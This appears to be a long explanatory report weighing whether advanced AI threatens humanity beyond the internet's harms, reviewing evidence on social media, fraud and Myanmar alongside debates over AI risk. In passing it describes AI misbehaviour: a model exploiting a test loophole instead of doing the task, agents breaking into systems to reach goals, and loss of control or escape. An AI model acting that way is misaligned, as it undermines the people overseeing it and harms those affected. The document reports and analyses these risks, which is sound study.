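# Does advanced AI threaten humanity beyond the harms the internet has already caused?

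## What the question asks

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI models, and the software agents that companies build on them, that match or exceed the strongest systems of 2026. General-purpose models write, program and reason about many subjects instead of doing one narrow job. People already blame the internet for harms including fraud, falsehood, abuse and damage to mental health. Those who accept that it has done such harm disagree about what AI will add. Some expect more of the same, others expect much more of the same, and a third group fears something the internet could never have caused, including human extinction.

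AI is often compared to social media. MIT Technology Review's *Let’s not make the same mistakes with AI* recalls that people once celebrated social platforms for sparking democratic uprisings in the Arab world, but by 2022 Americans blamed them for misinformation, coarser politics and partisan division. The article likens AI to social media as a technology that could change the world in many ways, some good for democracy. Mekelberg starts from the same history in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, but writes that the effects of the internet and social media so far could look like "a mere innocent blip" beside the power of AI. He was responding to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, who had estimated a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade.

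This disagreement is partly about facts and forecasts, but it also comes from the phrase "beyond the harms the internet has already caused", which can be read in at least three ways.

### Total harm, added harm and new kinds of harm

On the plainest reading, the question is whether AI will, over some period, do more total harm than the internet has done. A narrower reading covers only harm from AI that would not have occurred with the internet alone. Other people want to know whether AI can cause a kind of harm that the internet cannot.

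The answer can depend on whether the question is if AI adds harm, if it does more harm than the internet has, or if it causes a new kind of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that online fraud costs a country $100 million a year without AI and $130 million with it. The $30 million that AI adds matters to the victims, but it is far less than the internet's $100 million. It is also a familiar kind of harm, since thieves were already stealing from bank accounts. A new kind of harm might turn out to be small, or might never occur.

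The mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2026), in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, says yes to one reading of the question and no to another. She expects criminal gangs with armies of AI agents to break into banks on such a scale that within two years banks will have disconnected from the internet and customers will walk to a branch for cash. She guesses that the energy grid will have to disconnect too. That would be a great deal of added harm, yet she rejects the extinction scenarios. They all require people to give agents control of money, power and weapons, and she thinks people will refuse because the agents hack and make mistakes, and have already lost the public's trust. Her answer on total harm is less clear, since she adds that people might be better off in the long run without the internet.

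Her "no" depends on a prediction that people will show restraint. It also relies on disconnection from the internet as a defence. One of her readers, David Jao, replied by citing Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iranian uranium enrichment facilities even though they had no internet connection.

### Telling AI's harm from the internet's

Harms from AI are hard to separate from harms from the internet. People reach AI over the internet, and the recommendation systems that choose what social media users see are a form of AI. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) listed recommendation engines among the technology's current applications. If a feed steers a fourteen-year-old towards videos that make her ill, both technologies contributed. AI can also pick up bigotry from the internet and put more of it back. An article in Scientific American describes how text generators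 reproduce and amplify the bigotry in their training data, in an authoritative tone, until readers struggle to find sources they can trust.

We can separate AI's harms from the internet's by asking what would have happened without general-purpose AI. Feeds came before it, so their harm counts as the internet's, and only the difference that AI makes counts as AI's. Researchers use a similar idea called marginal risk. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) applied it to open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and asked how much risk these models add beyond that of existing technologies. For several forms of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found the existing research insufficient to answer the question. One way to get an answer is an uplift study, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a comparison of how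 well people do a task with an AI model and with a baseline such as the internet alone.

Where nobody can run an experiment, analysts build a model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks an attack into factors, including the chance that each tactic succeeds and the damage from each success. It estimates these first for attackers who use little or no AI, then asks experts how far AI shifts each one. A toy version shows why small shifts matter. Say 1,000 fraudsters each make 100 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500:

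1,000 × 100 × 0.01 × $500 = $500,000 a year.

Now let AI triple the attempts and double the success rate:

1,000 × 300 × 0.02 × $500 = $3,000,000 a year.

The added harm is $2.5 million. If every fraudster now uses AI, the total losses from "frauds involving AI" would be $3 million, which overstates AI's contribution because $500,000 of that would have been lost anyway.

Counts can also miss harm that AI contributes to indirectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a case in which AI helps a state track its rival's missiles and submarines. The rival fears losing its power to retaliate and strikes early in a crisis. AI would have raised the risk of that war even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

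Choosing a baseline is also difficult. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. It separates this from dangers that AI creates, such as a system that escapes control, which have no baseline to subtract. Where a baseline exists, the paper recommends measuring the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is a far greater loss than 5% more deaths from sharks. It also acknowledges that the right baseline is often unclear, since it could be the world without AI or the world with the AI already on sale. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of a slippery slope if developers measure each new model against the unsafe ones already in circulation. If ten releases each raise a risk by 10% over the one before, the risk ends up about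 2.6 times as high, even though each increase looks modest. A comparison with the internet needs the internet without general-purpose AI as its baseline, and that gets harder to observe every year.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. Websites and feeds show people pages and posts, and what happens next is mostly up to the person looking at the screen. An agent works toward a goal. Asked to repair a fault in a company's software, it will read the code, write a change, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, sometimes passing parts of the job to other agents. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can check a text before they act on it, whereas an agent's mistake may do damage before anyone can step in. At the end of 2025 they judged agents reliable on some programming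 tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the agents of late 2026 have surpassed that level. These agents still make mistakes, and O'Neil observes that they keep breaking into things because that was how they found to reach a goal somebody gave them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for continuous monitoring of systems as skilled at cyberattack as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could power agents that mount such attacks entirely on their own.

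### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the AI may work exactly as its maker designed it. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. In a mild case, a model trained to score well on a test exploits a loophole to raise its score instead of doing the task.

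The nuclear case above fits neither heading, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe call it structural. They compare it with the railways of 1914, whose interlocking timetables, on one much-debated reading of the First World War, forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation. The railways were neither misused nor faulty. In such cases, changing one person's conduct would barely affect the danger. Much of what people criticise about social media is structural too, so a comparison that covered only criminals and faulty machines would leave out many of the internet's harms.

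Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. If a company could not shut down one of its models for an afternoon, that might meet the definition. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this requires systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Misalignment bears on the tendency, so it is often discussed alongside loss of control, but people still control a misaligned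 system if they can switch it off.

People could also lose control slowly. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for a situation in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer direct what happens. The *Singapore Consensus* describes the same possibility, with AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence.

None of these terms specifies how much harm results. A global catastrophe is very large-scale harm across the world from which humanity could recover. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at about 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but they count everyone affected, not only those killed, and their examples range from the 1918 influenza to mass unemployment. An internet harm could meet this loose standard on numbers alone if it affected enough people.

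An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counts cases where civilisation survives but never reaches its technological potential, or reaches it in a dismal and irreparable form. A loss of control over AI could be much less severe than an existential catastrophe. Misuse could in principle cause one even if people kept control of the AI, for instance through an engineered pandemic.

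### Expected loss and irreversibility

Analysts compare a familiar harm with an unlikely disaster by calculating the expected loss from each. They multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on monitoring and regulating AI, defines AI risk this way, as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period.

One hypothetical danger is certain to kill 100,000 people over the next ten years. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people in that time, and otherwise kills nobody.

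- Certain danger: 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 expected deaths
- Improbable danger: 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 expected deaths

The improbable danger is ten times worse by this measure, even though it has a 999 in 1,000 chance of doing no harm during the decade. The ranking reverses if its probability is below one in 10,000, so the verdict depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

Bostrom accepts that no rigorous statistical method gives precise probabilities for the more speculative dangers, but he denies that this makes them negligible. He also argues that the possibility of error can raise a risk estimate. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in 100 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed and the true chance is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility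 that the analysis is flawed.

The method works poorly when the stakes are extremely large. Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. With stakes this large, almost any probability of extinction above zero outweighs the other harms, and evidence about the probability makes little difference. The figure also assumes that all lives count equally whenever they occur, even those of people who may never be born. Many people reject that assumption, and the case for taking AI seriously as a threat to people alive today does not depend on it.

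Whether humanity can recover from a disaster matters separately from how many people it kills. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the second war would kill 80 million more people than the first, which would kill 7.92 billion. Parfit held that those last deaths would be by far the greater loss, because they would leave no survivors to rebuild and would end human history.

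There is also a more practical reason, which holds even for someone unmoved by distant generations. Societies mostly learn to handle a technology by getting it wrong first. Banks change their procedures after losing money to fraudsters, and parents and legislators can respond to the effects they see from social media. Grey and Segerie stress that an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to add better safeguards afterwards. It is therefore dangerous to wait for firm evidence when people couldn't undo the harm, though waiting is sensible when they could. But caution can also do permanent harm. On Bostrom's wide definition, a stable world regime that blocked technological progress forever would itself be an existential catastrophe.

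### Three views

The first view is that AI is a technology like the internet, and will spread slowly enough for people to stay in charge of it and for societies to get better at withstanding harm and recovering from it. The second is that familiar harms such as fraud, false information, surveillance and job losses will grow and combine until they threaten whole institutions, even if no AI system turns against its makers. The third is that AI is a new kind of danger, because systems more capable than people could pursue aims nobody intended, and people could be unable to regain control.

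## What harm the internet has done

All three views are comparisons of AI with the internet, but researchers disagree about how much harm the internet has done. They have run randomised experiments on how it affects mood and political attitudes. They rely mostly on victims' complaints to study fraud, and on archived posts and interviews to study the violence in Myanmar.

### Mental health

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for serious harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that between about 2010 and 2015, children moved their social lives onto smartphones and lost sleep, attention and time with friends in person, and that some became addicted. Adolescent depression and self-harm rose over the same years, especially among girls. Haidt also thinks children are caught in a collective trap, because a child who quits alone loses touch with everyone who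 stays.

Few people dispute that young Americans' mental health got worse, but researchers disagree about the cause. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites survey figures in which 83% more people aged 18 to 23 reported a major depressive episode in 2018 than in 2008. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024, replied that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects of social media and found small and mixed ones. When depression and heavy use occur together, she thinks it is often because young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently.

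*The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found only a weak average link between the two in surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such surveys in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they use to measure well-being and what they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran a very large number of these analyses and compared the results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes had an almost equally negative association with well-being. Haidt and his collaborator Jean Twenge object that this average mixes girls with boys and Instagram with television, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. They are right that an average can hide such differences, but surveys of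 this kind still can't show whether the social media use or the unhappiness came first.

Facebook's early history offers a better test. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in batches, until anyone could join in September 2006. Braghieri and colleagues matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a national survey of student health. Suppose that the share of depressed students rises from 25% to 29% at a college when Facebook arrives, and from 25% to 27% over the same period at a college still waiting for it. The first college would have been expected to see a rise of 2 percentage points without Facebook, so the estimated effect of Facebook is the other 2 points. This method works only if depression would otherwise have changed by the same amount at both colleges. The researchers found no sign that trends at the colleges were diverging in the semesters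 before Facebook arrived.

Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a student who had been in the middle would now be worse off than about 53% of the earlier students, instead of 50%. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that an effect of this size would raise the share of students with depression from 25% to about 27%. The effect is about 22% as large as that of losing a job. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15 standard deviations, based on its standard error.

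Much of the effect seems to come from students comparing themselves with each other. The effect was stronger among students who might feel left out because they lived off campus, had less money or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' use of other drugs, which fits what people were posting at the time.

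Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among US college students between 2000 and 2019. That figure deserves little weight because they assume that Facebook had the same effect for 15 years and that the harm did not build up with exposure, although their own results suggest that it did. Facebook in 2005 also lacked many later features and was not used by twelve-year-olds.

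Experiments in which people leave social media give similar results. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The group gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family, and reported slightly better well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also knew less about the news. As Braghieri and colleagues point out, the main sample included only people who would accept $102 or less to stay off Facebook, and participants knew what they were being paid to do. A much larger experiment, with about 35,000 users, took place before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports that deactivation improved emotional state by about 0.06 standard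 deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

None of these experiments fully tests Haidt's collective trap, because everyone else stayed online. The college study tests it better, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. The effect on severe depression in that study (0.07 standard deviations) was close to the effect on depressed feelings in the 2020 paper (0.09). This may mean that most of the harm comes from a person's own use, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence.

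Reviews of the evidence have not settled whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. A US National Academies committee concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the evidence did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, though it took the risks to some young people seriously. *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health* (Christopher Ferguson, 2024) pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch answered that many of the experiments were too short, because heavy users may feel worse for the first few days after they stop. For *A Consensus Statement on Potential Negative Effects of Smartphone and Social Media Use on Adolescent Mental Health*, Valerio Capraro and colleagues (2025) asked more than 120 researchers about Haidt's main claims. Most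 agreed that heavy use is correlated with poor sleep and attention problems, but they wanted stronger evidence on whether it causes them.

The internet as a whole looks better than social media does. In *A Multiverse Analysis of the Associations Between Internet Use and Well-Being*, Vuorre and Przybylski (2024) fitted more than 33,000 versions of a statistical model to polling data on 2.4 million people in 168 countries. In about 85% of the versions, people who had internet access or used the internet reported significantly higher well-being, and in fewer than 1% they reported significantly lower well-being. One notable exception was women aged 15 to 24, who were less happy with the place where they lived if they used the internet. The study is correlational, and people with good internet connections tend to have other advantages that statistical adjustment may not remove.

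The best evidence therefore suggests that social media does a small amount of harm on average, at least to young adults. It doesn't show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression, and it can't rule out severe harm to a minority.

### The trials of 2026

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of more than 1,500 similar cases against social media companies. A 20-year-old woman blamed them for her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jurors found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, knew of the danger, failed to warn users and caused her substantial harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). Her lawyers focused on the apps' design rather than the content she saw (KIOS, 2026, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms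 trial*). She won $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta liable for 70%.

The defence disputed the cause there too. It questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and suggested that alleged abuse by her parents had caused her problems, as FOX 11 reported in *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta said that teen mental health was "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Meta and Google both said they would appeal. In June they asked the judge to overturn the verdict and she refused, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

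The next test cases produced no verdicts. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that two later plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district due for trial settled with every company. Snap, the maker of Snapchat and the last defendant in the second Los Angeles trial, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

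State governments got far more money. Several days into a trial in Oakland in August, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. Reports give different totals, partly because they count different groups of states. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) describes a deal with 47 states, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* describes a $17.1 billion deal with 29. Of the full sum, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*.

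In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. In October, a judge in the state imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in a separate case, in which a jury had found that the company misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta says it will appeal the $25 billion penalty.

These sums do not measure the harm to children. Companies settle partly to limit legal costs and keep executives off the witness stand, as The Straits Times points out in *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026), and sources close to Meta told AFP that it had settled the Los Angeles case for business reasons. The March verdict is more informative, because twelve people heard weeks of evidence and decided that design had hurt one user. That verdict could be correct even if Odgers is right about the average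 teenager.

### Elections

Critics had blamed ranking algorithms for sorting people into hostile camps. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics design experiments to test this on consenting Facebook and Instagram users, while its own staff handled the raw data. The academics changed what users saw for about three months and measured their attitudes.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, including more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources that about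 23,000 users saw by roughly a third. They detected no effect on polarisation.

*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott et al., 2024) found that six weeks away from Facebook or Instagram did not significantly change polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. These results came from the same deactivation experiment that later showed the small gains in mood. People who left Facebook knew less about current events. They may also have been slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

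The experiments have two weaknesses. First, they lasted only three months, in the middle of a bitter campaign, and began after people had used these platforms for over a decade. Changing an individual's feed could not undo the platforms' influence on politicians, newspapers and friends. Second, Meta took emergency measures around the election to reduce misinformation. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter to *Science* in 2024 that these measures made the ordinary feed appear to contain less misinformation than it usually did.

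A later experiment did find an effect. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser tool to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's feeds on X, without the company's help. Users who saw less hostility for ten days felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The change is modest, and nobody knows if it lasts. This evidence falls well short of showing that algorithms caused American polarisation.

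### Myanmar and ethnic violence

The most serious accusation against a social media company concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Most people in Myanmar had come online only a few years earlier, through cheap phones, and many used little of the internet besides Facebook. Soldiers and nationalists used it to spread rumours and to portray the Rohingya as vermin and invaders, and Facebook had few staff who could read Burmese.

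UN investigators, in the *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018), called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and its response slow and ineffective. Earlier that year, the head of the mission had gone further and told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", but the report asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence. Later that year BSR, a consultancy Facebook had hired, concluded in *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018) that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, and the company agreed.

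Amnesty International put more of the blame on the platform itself. Its report *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argued that Meta's algorithms had promoted hateful posts because those posts kept people engaged, and that the company had substantially contributed to the abuses. In 2024, a separate UN body that collects evidence for prosecutions found that the military had secretly run a network of Facebook pages that published more than 10,000 posts containing hate speech.

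These inquiries show that Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya and that the company failed to stop it despite repeated warnings, but they can't establish how many fewer Rohingya would have died without Facebook. The army already had weapons, plans and a long history of persecuting them, and earlier waves of violence took place when few people in Myanmar were online.

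Statistical studies from elsewhere make it more plausible that social media contributed to the violence in Myanmar. Braghieri and colleagues cite research that used the spread of Twitter, and of the network VK in Russia, to estimate effects on hate crime. Both networks increased it. In the Russian study, by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2019), the increase came in cities where nationalist feeling was already strong. That pattern would fit Myanmar, though hate crimes in Russian cities are very different from a military campaign.

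### Online crime

Victims reported $20.877 billion of losses for 2025 to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was 26% more than in 2024 and about five times the $4.2 billion reported for 2020. The 2025 losses come to roughly $60 for each person in the United States. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of those losses.

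Victims lost $8.6 billion to investment fraud, mostly through cryptocurrency schemes. The criminal contacts the victim by text, advertisement or dating app, moves the conversation to a private messaging service and recommends a fake trading site. The site displays invented profits so that the victim will put in more money, sometimes borrowed. When the victim tries to withdraw, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then vanish. Thieves took another $3 billion through business email compromise, in which they break into or imitate a company's email account and divert its payments. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of losses, more than any other age group.

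When a victim sends money to a fake website, there is little doubt that the internet caused the loss, but total losses are hard to measure. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, notes that the FBI's figures rely entirely on incidents people submit, and an unknown number of victims never report. Businesses that do report may leave out most of their loss. The FBI recorded just $32 million for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. That figure normally excludes lost business, wages and equipment and the cost of repairs by outside firms, and some victims give no amount.

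In 2024, Americans aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC estimated that their actual losses were between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. For consumers of all ages, its estimate went as high as $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. These estimates include fraud that happened offline.

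The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), from an advocacy group, put the cost of online scams and crimes at $119 billion for 2024. In an update, the group multiplied the FBI's 2025 total by 7.1 to reach $148.2 billion. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the multiplier. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites law enforcement agencies' belief that 2% to 6.7% of victims report their losses. If unreported losses were as large on average as reported ones, the FBI's figure would imply a true total between about $310 billion and $1 trillion. That range is hard to believe. The typical unreported loss should be smaller, since people who lose their savings are probably more likely to file a complaint than people who lose $50.

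The reported total can also overstate the losses the internet has caused. Some victims file twice, and the FBI removes duplicate losses where it can. More importantly, swindlers worked by post and telephone long before the internet, and some of today's frauds would have happened without it. Gold courier scams, which cost victims $312 million in 2025, end with someone collecting cash or precious metal in person. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the total would have been lost anyway.

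Money is sometimes the wrong measure of harm. In 2025, the FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, a form of blackmail in which criminals threaten to publish someone's sexual images. People under 20 made 11,316 of these reports and lost about $1.3 million, or about $115 per report. That is a tiny share of the national total, but the amount measures almost none of the harm done to them. The total also leaves out the harm to people whom criminal gangs in Southeast Asia traffic and force to run the cryptocurrency scams.

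### What people would pay to keep it

Most of what people do online is free, so national accounts miss much of its value. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) tried to measure that value by asking people to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated sum. They varied the sum to find the price at which half would give it up. In 2017, the median price for a year without search engines was about $17,500, compared with about $8,400 for email and $322 for social media.

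Even the $148 billion estimate of online crime is only about $440 per American, far below the value Americans put on search alone. The comparison is rough because most of these choices were hypothetical, although some of the Facebook offers were real and the median user still wanted around $40 to $50 to give it up for a month. People may also name a high price for search because they imagine losing it while their colleagues and competitors keep it.

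That last problem matters most for social media. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested it with US college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks and $47 to give up Instagram, as long as other students stayed. When the researchers then offered to deactivate everyone's accounts together, students would pay an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

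A conventional valuation would count the $59 as a benefit of TikTok. For many students, it was partly compensation for being left out, a harm that TikTok creates. This evidence supports Haidt's claim about a collective trap better than most of the mental health data does, though it covers only two platforms and one age group. Nothing similar exists for email or maps, and few people would pay to abolish them.

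### How large the baseline is

The internet's harms can't be added into a single total because fraud, depression and ethnic cleansing have no common unit. The United States alone loses at least $20 billion a year to reported internet crime, and quite possibly more than $100 billion, though these figures include fraud that would have happened offline anyway. The estimate of two extra cases of depression per 100 college students would mean a great many people if it held for social media users generally, but nobody has shown that it does. The evidence is poorer for younger children, the group that worries parents most.

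About 4.3 billion people had social media accounts in 2021, according to figures cited by Braghieri and colleagues, so even a trivial harm to each would meet Grey and Segerie's loose standard for a global catastrophe. The internet would fall far short of that standard if only death or serious injury counted. Many people died in Myanmar, but the share of those deaths attributable to Facebook is still unknown.

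## The case that AI is a technology like the internet

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have large effects. They think AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They also warn that AI could bring upheaval like that of the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and inequality.

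Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology because they expect it to affect society as electricity and the internet did. Those technologies took decades to change the economy, because people had to find uses for them and reorganise their work. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the view that AI is like a new species that will determine its own future, and they argue that people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs or drastic laws.

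*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that normal technologies can still surprise everyone. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions, while many people predicted that AI would be used to manipulate elections, which had not happened when the guide was written. The guide calls its forecast the median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. A median forecast can be correct even if a much worse outcome is fairly likely.

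### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Application turns a method into a product. Diffusion spreads the product into everyday use, which can require people to change their habits, companies to reorganise work and legislatures to change the law. Most benefits and harms arise when people use the product, so faster invention does little good or harm if the later stages stay slow.

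Suppose, using made-up figures, that invention takes 2 years, application 5 and diffusion 15, or 22 in total. If AI systems learned to do AI research and made invention ten times as fast, the total would fall to 20.2 years. Real stages overlap, and better AI could speed up the later ones too. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of what slows those stages is outside the technology, so a more capable model can't remove it.

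Progress in AI methods also has limits. Computing power is expensive, and AI researchers have tended to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Applying AI is slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they have to practise on real roads, where an error can kill someone. Companies could therefore expand testing only a little at a time, which took more than two decades. Other products take time because they need knowledge that an organisation's staff have never written down, or experiments on people, such as drug trials.

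A product that does well in testing can also fail in use. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the test data it was partly "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. Such failures give hospitals and their regulators good reason to be cautious about introducing these tools quickly.

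New technologies spread slowly even where nobody's life is at risk. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electrification until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom. Software reaches users much faster than electric motors did, but people can have access to it without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day.

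These limits slow the harms that depend on wide adoption, such as job losses or bad automated decisions in hospitals. They do much less to slow criminals, who can use AI without a committee's approval. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but denied that its dangers did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede the point about criminals in their May 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that the danger from attackers depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. That may be right, but slow diffusion doesn't support it.

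### Why people would keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that poorly controlled AI is bad business. They imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the instruction literally might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail long before they acquire much power. This is one reason they regard a catastrophe from misalignment as speculative.

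Companies can control an AI agent without having a person approve every action. They can give it access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install automatic cut-offs, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. Engineers have long used such methods on other hazardous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for these methods to grow along with AI, since buyers will want products that do what they are told.

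Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. They think poor safety helped cause both failures. But four companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit it was not yet clear how much an aggressive approach would hurt the fourth, Tesla. Regulators also took away Cruise's licence, so its failure was not purely the market's response to poor safety.

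That fits the longer history. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all neglected safety while other people bore the harm, and they stopped competing this way when regulation made them pay for it. So the business argument depends on competent regulators. It also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission when the question is whether AI threatens humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside because of its secrecy and different incentives.

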